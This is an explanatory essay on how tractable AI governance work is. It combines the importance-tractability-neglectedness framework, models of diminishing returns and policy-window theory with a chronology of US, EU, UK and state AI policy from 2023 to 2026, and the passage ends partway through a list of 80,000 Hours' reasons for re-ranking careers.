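# How Tractable Is AI Governance Work After the 2023 Surge in Policy Attention?

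## What tractability means for policy work

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, standards, treaties and company rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that very capable AI systems help someone kill large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered pathogen, or that humans lose control of such systems. In 2023 governments, legislatures and international summits took up that risk within a few months of one another. People who decide where money and careers should go then had to revise their estimate of how much one more unit of policy effort would reduce the risk.

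The question comes up when a foundation divides a budget between policy groups and technical safety research, which develops methods that make AI systems behave as intended or reveal when they do not. It also comes up when a graduate chooses between a fellowship in Congress and a doctorate in machine learning. Both need to know the marginal value of AI policy work, which is the good the next dollar or person would do given everyone already at work, rather than the good it has done on average.

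### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for such estimates comes from Holden Karnofsky, who according to EA Forum's *ITN framework* developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave its three factors units:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
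- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what the foundation and the graduate want to know. The other terms cancel because "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, while "% increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

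Tractability here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It is the share of a problem solved by a given proportional increase in the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness determines how large that increase is when one person joins the field. One more person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 and a 0.2% increase in a field of 500.

In this bare form, the formula is true by definition. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that it holds whatever the relation between effort and progress, so it cannot predict what further effort will achieve. Predicting that requires assuming a curve that relates progress to effort.

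### Logarithmic returns

People usually assume a logarithmic curve, in which progress is k × ln(R), where R is the resources in the field and k is a constant. Every doubling of R then adds the same amount of progress. Going from 100 people to 200 adds k × ln(2), and so does going from 500 to 1,000, though that takes five times as many recruits. One more person adds roughly k/R, the slope of the curve, where k is the field's tractability and 1/R is its neglectedness.

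If the field grows from 100 people to 500, the slope falls from k/100 to k/500, so an extra person adds a fifth as much as before. To keep that person's value unchanged, k must rise fivefold.

A surge of political attention is therefore hard to interpret. It may well raise k, because officials return calls and legislators want draft bills, but it also draws people into the field, which raises R. If k triples while the headcount quintuples, the field is three times as tractable, but an extra person is worth three fifths as much as before. An increase in the tractability of AI policy alone doesn't show whether more people should go into it.

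To judge whether a fivefold rise in k is large, we can compare it with the range of tractability in Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*. Kwa's baseline is a problem that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in resources, for the same 10% chance. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Kwa thinks most problems worth analysing lie between these limits, unless nobody has a plan of attack or the returns are far from logarithmic. The table places some hypothetical cases on this scale.

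| People in the field | Share of the problem solved by the next doubling | Share solved by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.09% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.14% |

From a baseline of 10% per doubling, an extra person is as valuable as before only if the next doubling of the field would solve half the problem, which is a strong claim. It is a weaker claim for someone who thought policy work nearly hopeless before 2023, because a fivefold rise from 1% per doubling reaches only 5%. Two people can therefore see the same events, agree on how many newcomers arrived, and still disagree about the value of an extra person because they began with different opinions of the field.

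One argument for logarithmic returns applies to areas made up of many separate problems, and Cotton-Barratt gives the example of lobbying for a range of related policy changes. He assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that solving hard problems brings no more benefit on average than solving easy ones, and that no single success matters far more than the rest. If people take the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in total effort solves about as many problems as the previous one. The pattern roughly holds even when people choose problems less sensibly. In a toy model of 100 problems, with effort spread equally over all of them, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the return after 200, where the logarithm predicts a fifth. He expects the approximation to fail at the beginning and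 end of a field. The assumption that no single success matters far more than the rest is also doubtful for AI policy, where one treaty or licensing law might matter more than everything else put together.

The other argument is about a single problem of unknown difficulty, a class in which Cotton-Barratt tentatively includes political lobbying for systemic change. Suppose a treaty will be signed as soon as its advocates have put in enough work, but nobody knows whether that means 10 person-years or 10,000. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, each doubling of effort within it adds ln(2)/ln(1,000), or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success.

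Neither argument rests on data about AI policy. In a comment on Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt called the logarithmic model "an ignorance prior", to be dropped as soon as one knows more about the problem. He gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

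The answer depends a good deal on the exact curve. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve on which marginal value falls more slowly, in proportion to R to the power of −0.375. On that curve, fivefold growth leaves an extra unit worth 55% of its old value, and k would have to rise only 1.8-fold to compensate. The answer also depends on what R measures. Cotton-Barratt's models concern all the effort invested so far, and a field that quintupled its staff last year has not yet quintupled its accumulated work.

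### Jumps and harms

Because a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't, a smooth curve can describe progress in policy work only as an average over possible outcomes. An actual campaign goes a long time without visible progress and then, with luck, makes a sudden gain. A year without a new law is therefore weak evidence that the year's work was worthless. Similarly, one famous victory does little to show that the next dollar will achieve as much.

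finm draws a further consequence for all-or-nothing problems, among which he counts some policy changes. The less anyone knows about how much effort success requires, the smaller the chance that a given addition makes the difference. Widen the range in the treaty example to between 1 person-year and 1 million, and a doubling adds 5 percentage points where it used to add 10. His target is a familiar line of reasoning: the world is not on track, one more push would probably do it, so nearly all the value is at stake in the push. That treats a best guess about difficulty as though it were knowledge. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error also runs the other way. A person whose best guess is that the effort will fail even with help may give up too early, having ignored the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks.

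A logarithmic curve also never falls, but policy work can do harm. A badly drafted rule may keep a useless test in law for a decade, and a clumsy campaign may turn a political party against the whole subject. A commenter on Kwa's post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, thought almost every intervention he looked into in that area was as likely to be net negative as net positive. The remark is secondhand, and it covers only whether the effects are good or bad, not how large they are. But if it is even roughly right, k for an arbitrary piece of policy work could be close to zero, and much of the value would come from telling good proposals from bad ones before pressing for any.

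### Four meanings of "tractable"

People arguing about AI policy often treat four different things as one. To illustrate, a law might require outside testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, before a company may release it.

Political feasibility is the chance that the legislature passes a law, and it can be high even for a law that does nothing. Whether a law that requires testing AI systems reduces risk depends on whether the tests can detect dangerous behaviour, whether the regulator has staff who can run them, and whether companies can move the risky work somewhere the law does not reach. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how policies come about, separates adoption from outcomes because a gap often remains between the two.

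It also matters what caused the law. Cotton-Barratt values extra work by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what one expects to happen with it and without it. If the bill was going to pass anyway, the campaign for it achieved little, however good the law. Cotton-Barratt also says, in his comments on finm's post, that extra work on all-or-nothing problems often brings forward a solution that would have come eventually. Getting a testing law two years earlier might be worth nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on when dangerous systems arrive.

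Tractability, in the formula's sense, depends on all of these factors together. For a single measure, the value of extra effort is the change it makes in the chance of adoption, multiplied by the reduction in risk if the measure is adopted. Suppose a popular transparency bill has a 90% chance of passing, a further campaign would raise that to 91%, and the law would cut the risk by 1%. Suppose also that a strict licensing bill has a 5% chance, a campaign would raise that to 8%, and the law would cut the risk by 10%. The licensing campaign is worth thirty times as much, even though its bill would still have a 92% chance of failing.

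Ambitious bills don't always win. The measures that would constrain companies most tend to be the least feasible, because companies fight them hardest, so multiplying average effect by average feasibility gives a misleading estimate. finm illustrates this with a puzzle in a closed box. A coin toss has decided whether the puzzle is nearly impossible, with a prize of $1,000, or trivial, with a prize of $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, so multiplying them values an attempt at $250. An attempt is actually worth less than a dollar, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Combining the benefits of a strict treaty with the odds of a voluntary code is the same error.

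Estimates can also mislead when they define the problem broadly and the resources narrowly. It is easy to count all of AI catastrophe as the problem but only the staff of a few dozen non-profit groups as the resources. This leaves civil servants, academics, standards bodies and company lawyers who work on the same rules out of R, so the field looks less crowded than it is. There may also be a limit to what policy can achieve, however much money is spent. A law can require a safety method, but if nobody has invented one, the requirement achieves little beyond delay. Errors also compound. If three factors are each three times too high, the answer is 27 times too high, and optimism about a field is likely to push all three the same way. For all-or-nothing problems, finm suggests directly estimating the value of success and the chance that the extra effort makes the difference, which at least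 makes the guesswork explicit.

### Policy windows

So far k has been a constant, or something that shifted once. Political scientists have long thought that the chance of changing policy varies sharply over time. The standard account is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently of one another. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, define them roughly as follows:

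- In the problem stream, attention lurches to some issue, perhaps because of a focusing event such as an accident. Very few issues get this far.
- In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions, criticise them and recombine them until other specialists find them acceptable. This is slow.
- In the politics stream, those in power acquire the motive and the opportunity to act, for example after a change of government or a shift in the public mood.

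A policy window is a period in which the three streams can come together. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting and stress the role of policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and money in connecting their favoured solution to a problem that has attention.

Policy solutions usually have to exist before an issue gets attention. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often moves on before anyone can consider options from scratch, and most opportunities for policy change pass unused. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* similarly advises people to build expertise and contacts early, because someone who switches to an issue once it is prominent may arrive too late. It cites the biosecurity specialists who became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 struck. The guide's historical examples vary more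 in speed. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, but it restricted cigarette advertising only nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. The smoking case looks more like slow accumulation than a brief opportunity.

This means that effort in a quiet year may show no result until much later, and its value in the formula depends on the odds that a window opens in time. Researchers disagree about how far advocates can improve those odds. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers "waiting for the big wave", who can be ready for it but cannot create it. Signé reviews later work that gives some actors more power, including research by Khanal and colleagues, who find that large technology companies shape all three streams through lobbying, research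 funding and control of digital infrastructure.

Attention alone does not open a policy window. In research that Signé summarises, Birkland found that a focusing event's effects depend on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, from a later decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether the proposal becomes law. Schiff found that public attention to the economic side of AI on social media led congressional attention, but discussion of its ethics had no such influence.

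Kingdon's terms are easy to use loosely. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of the field which found that researchers share the terms but not their definitions, and the problem is worse in ordinary debate. Someone who says the window for AI policy has closed may mean that newspapers have lost interest, that the available proposals turned out to be unworkable, or that a hostile government has taken office. Draft bills and trained staff keep their value through a lull in the news, but they may be of little use under a hostile government until the next election. If the proposals were unworkable, they need more research.

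## What governments did from 2023 to 2026

Whether the window for AI policy closed after 2023 depends partly on which government actions still have any effect. Governments took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023 and 2024, backed away from it in 2025 and returned to it in 2026. This pattern best fits the US federal government and the international summits. France was resisting EU rules for general-purpose AI by late 2023, well before the retreat, and California and New York enacted frontier AI laws during it.

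These measures differ considerably in legal force. A statute or an EU regulation can require a company to do something and set fines for refusing. An American executive order instructs federal agencies, so it affects companies only where an existing statute gives those agencies power over them, and a later president can cancel it by signing a new order. Declarations by governments and pledges by companies have no legal force, although breaking one may damage the reputation of the government or company that made it.

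### The surge of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

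Neither the letters nor the hearings changed any company's legal duties. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI that autumn, and both chambers continued to explore legislation through 2024. In December 2025, a tracker of federal AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe (2025) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

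The White House moved faster by seeking voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to President Biden that included testing models for biological and cyber risks before release. Later that year the G7, a group of large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code covers biological threats and the possibility of models copying themselves. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, has said that it drew heavily on the company commitments (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

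Biden's executive order followed on October 30. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, most of which are instructions to agencies on subjects such as civil rights, immigration and federal purchasing. The important part for catastrophic risk was a reporting duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

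The White House wrote in the order that safe AI needs "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". But a company could meet the reporting duty whatever its evaluations found. The order required no one to pass a test and gave no official the power to stop a release.

Two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The declaration created no obligations. Two new government bodies for testing frontier models proved more durable. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce for which ministers had announced £100 million earlier that year. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and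 Technology, in the Commerce Department. Neither could compel a company to hand over a model, so both relied on voluntary access. Japan, Canada and South Korea then announced their own institutes, and in autumn 2024 the United States brought several of these bodies together in an international network.

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. As written, this is among the strictest limits any frontier company accepted in these years, but each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it.

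The European Union was the only large jurisdiction to write such duties into law during the surge. Its AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU scrambled to adapt the Act to generative models after ChatGPT. France had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose systems, but about eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in a paper arguing for self-regulation instead. Kraus connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former secretary of state, warned that the Act could kill the firm.

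The compromise entered into force on August 1, 2024, with two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. These duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026.

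By the end of 2024, the results were already uneven. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reported that California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, had failed, that Britain's new Labour government was mostly keeping its predecessor's commitments, and that Biden's executive order on AI was in danger.

### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation ended the order's testing and reporting requirements, which the law firm Linklaters singles out in its account. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it. On January 23, Trump signed a replacement order whose central policy, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, is to "sustain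 and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The third summit met in Paris in February under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and he criticised "hand-wringing" about safety. France announced investments of more than €100 billion. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which was mostly about inclusion, ethics and sustainability. Companies had agreed in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and about a dozen had done so by then or soon after.

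Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. Within days of the summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gained the task of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These changes affected work on catastrophic risk less than the headlines suggested. The subjects the British institute dropped had little to do with mass casualties or loss of control, and CAISI kept responsibility for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

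In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI. The budget bill that the House passed in May included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This was pre-emption, in which a federal rule blocks state laws, and it came without a federal safety law to replace them. Support extended beyond Republicans. Kraus notes that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, backed a moratorium although he had signed a major state AI law the year before. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision from the bill.

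A second attempt failed in early December, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer, and Trump then signed an executive order that month, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Under a draft that Transformer published in November, an "AI Litigation Task Force" would challenge state laws in court. The president cannot annul a state law by order, so the effect depends on winning those cases. The Justice Department has since joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law that deals with algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

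State legislatures meanwhile passed the first American statutes that impose safety requirements on frontier AI developers. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stricter provision, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December to replace the whole text with the wording of California's law. She signed the act later that month on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along those lines. The rewritten law omits the ban on releasing such models and takes effect in January 2027.

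The EU retreated only partly from regulating AI. In the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, by a year or more. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply as scheduled on August 2, 2025, a few weeks after the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

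### The return in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington afterwards. According to Bullock, the Trump administration had until then spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to pre-empt state safety laws.

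Officials wanted to use the model as well as restrain it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. The administration pressed for federal agencies to get Mythos so they could look for security flaws in their own networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). In May, large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

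Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI in May 2026, then signed it on June 2 without a public ceremony. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models, and the final version asked for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The official text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409).

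Under the order, agencies had 60 days to build classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get access before the public does. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

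Trump included a clause in the section on frontier models stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The tests are also limited to cyber capabilities and leave out engineered pathogens and loss of control.

Trump's order only loosely resembles the safety review he had abolished seventeen months earlier, though a headline at the marketing news site PPC Land presented it as a revival. Biden required developers of models above a public threshold to report on their training runs and tests, and his review covered several kinds of danger. Trump's order covers only one kind, and it lets officials examine the model itself if the company agrees. They could learn more from that than from a report. Outsiders can't tell which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds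 that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

It is hard to establish how the arrangement works in practice. An official said the voluntary framework was finished by its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

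Trump signed a separate accord with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on September 29 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies' promises had no deadlines until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and is to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' work.

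Some evidence suggests that federal pressure is now stronger than the label "voluntary" implies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said in early December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026), a machine-written summary, describes a new requirement, dated October 9, that all AI companies report security incidents, with unclear penalties. The summary is too weak a source to establish that a binding federal duty exists, so the count below excludes the requirement.

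The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission approached Anthropic before it had these powers. PPC Land reports that on June 1, the day before Trump signed his order, the Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos.

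Congress was still considering pre-empting state AI laws in 2026. In early June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs. In July the two introduced one part of it as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

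By December 4 there were three federal proposals on frontier AI. Unlike the June draft, none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe how the proposals differ.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would do the testing. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
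- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would set up full licensing, so that a developer needed approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations for testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep within bounds on how fast capabilities grow, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

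The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal backing from both parties, though Celeste Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. All three proposals came after the November midterm elections and before the new Congress sits in January, so their sponsors may have to reintroduce them.

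On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain still has no statute on frontier AI. Successive governments have put off a bill, and Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first.

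### What lasted

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Binding" means binding on companies, because an executive order can require agencies to act while leaving companies free to refuse.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Addresses catastrophic risk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments, July 2023 | No | Partly | No formal repeal, no enforcement |
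| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Yes, a reporting duty | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | No | Yes | Stands, no enforcement |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes | Stands as a statement |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No | Yes | Operating as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No | Yes | Operating as CAISI |
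| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No | Yes | Stand, no enforcement |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, August 2024 | Yes | Yes, in the upper tier | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Hardly | Stands without the US and UK |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Would have blocked state duties | Indirectly | Defeated twice |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
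| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | No | Indirectly | In force, but cannot itself annul a state law |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Trump's order after Mythos, June 2026 | No | Cyberattacks only | In force |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Partly | In force, first deadline December 31 |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Undecided | Yes | Proposal |
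| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, December 2026 | Would be | Yes | Not law |

Without the Paris statement, the two attempts to stop the states, and the proposals, twelve measures remain that governments adopted or obtained to reduce risk. All except Biden's order are still in place.

That figure makes the record look better than it is, because five of the eleven are declarations or pledges, which lose influence without anyone repealing them. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, for example, leading AI companies signed an accord against the use of AI to disrupt elections. It expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. The G7 never withdrew its code of conduct, but its leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Trump's June order is also optional for companies. Without these six, two institutes and three laws remain,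 and one of the laws has yet to take effect.

Institutions have the best record. Both of the institutes founded in 2023 outlived the governments that created them and continued their testing work after being renamed. The American institute did so under a president who had cancelled the rest of his predecessor's AI policy. Neither institute can compel companies to do anything, so their survival placed little burden on the industry.

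Governments adopted four disclosure duties. The EU's and California's are in force, New York's starts in January, and Biden's is no longer in effect. Biden's rested on an executive order and the other three on legislation, so legal form may explain the difference better than anything about disclosure. In Seoul, companies volunteered to publish safety frameworks, and California then made publication compulsory. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on that requirement across American states and other countries, despite the change in political mood.

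Binding limits on what companies may build or release have mostly failed before adoption. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York's rewrite of its bill removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Trump disclaimed licensing in the order that renewed federal involvement. The only such limit in force is the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks, backed by the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model. It has been enforceable for four months, too short a time to tell whether such a limit will last once a company has reason to fight it.

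## The case that policy is where extra effort now does most

Between 2023 and 2026, several people and organisations that had ranked AI policy below technical research, or had doubted that anyone knew how to do it well, made it their top priority. Some thought policy had become easier, while others had mainly lost faith in technical research.

### Low estimates before 2023

Around 2017 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, judged in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* that developing solutions was worth more than advocacy, because there were so few good proposals to advocate. His nearly complete list of places doing serious policy research on very advanced AI had eight entries, and he estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with such systems. The field was very neglected, but a newcomer had little to work with.

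Open Philanthropy had a more basic problem. It could not tell which policies would help. Its 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gave the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk or might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, called this "sign uncertainty" and used a hypothetical grant to show how it lowers expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces the expected value to 20, even though success is twice as likely as harm. Muehlhauser met this problem more often in governance than in grants for technical work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

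He accepted that policy can achieve a great deal. His post opens with a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons that two American foundations helped to fund in 1991. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation later that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. AI governance had no comparable report with a specific proposal that a funder had good reason to think beneficial. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published by the same funder under its new name, Coefficient Giving, also says there were few obvious interventions in the early years.

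By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and had found very little agreement on which were even beneficial. In October and November 2022 Open Philanthropy had the think tank Rethink Priorities put the question more systematically. The resulting *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people, of whom 107 replied, and asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. A list that long suggests how unsettled the field was just before ChatGPT appeared.

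Many people also expected outreach to backfire. A July 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, describes the response to a 2022 forum post that urged more people to work on buying time instead of technical research. The prevailing reply was that outreach does harm when done badly, and that people would do it badly. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, still warned in 2023 that advocacy could provoke a backlash or polarise opinion. It also knew of few openings for advocates.

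### The 80,000 Hours re-ranking

Muehlhauser (2023) changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published that April, he wrote that he had earlier struggled to find good goals but that much had changed since. His ideas included licences for developing frontier models, safety tests with some independent evaluation, incident reporting, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He warned that any of the twelve could turn out to be harmful and that none was detailed enough for a government to implement at once. The EU's rules for the most capable models now require versions of at least three of them (model evaluation, incident reporting and protection against theft).

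80,000 Hours took longer to favor policy work. In 2023 it still saw few concrete proposals ready for adoption, and as late as April 2024 it listed technical safety research above governance. In August 2024 it swapped the two, putting AI governance and policy first among its recommended careers. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons, eight of which fit the three factors of the formula fairly well.

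- **Tractability.** Experts had grown more enthusiastic about technical AI governance, which uses technical skill to make rules workable, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities. Policy jobs inside AI companies looked more influential than before. Openings were multiplying, and governments seemed readier to act.
- **Neglectedness.** The field was less developed than technical safety research. Companies had also begun to fight rules that would reduce risk, so such rules plausibly needed more defenders.
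- **Importance.** Policy can address misuse, lasting totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds as well as misaligned AI. It can buy time for safety research. A technical breakthrough would also need rules to ensure that every company used it.

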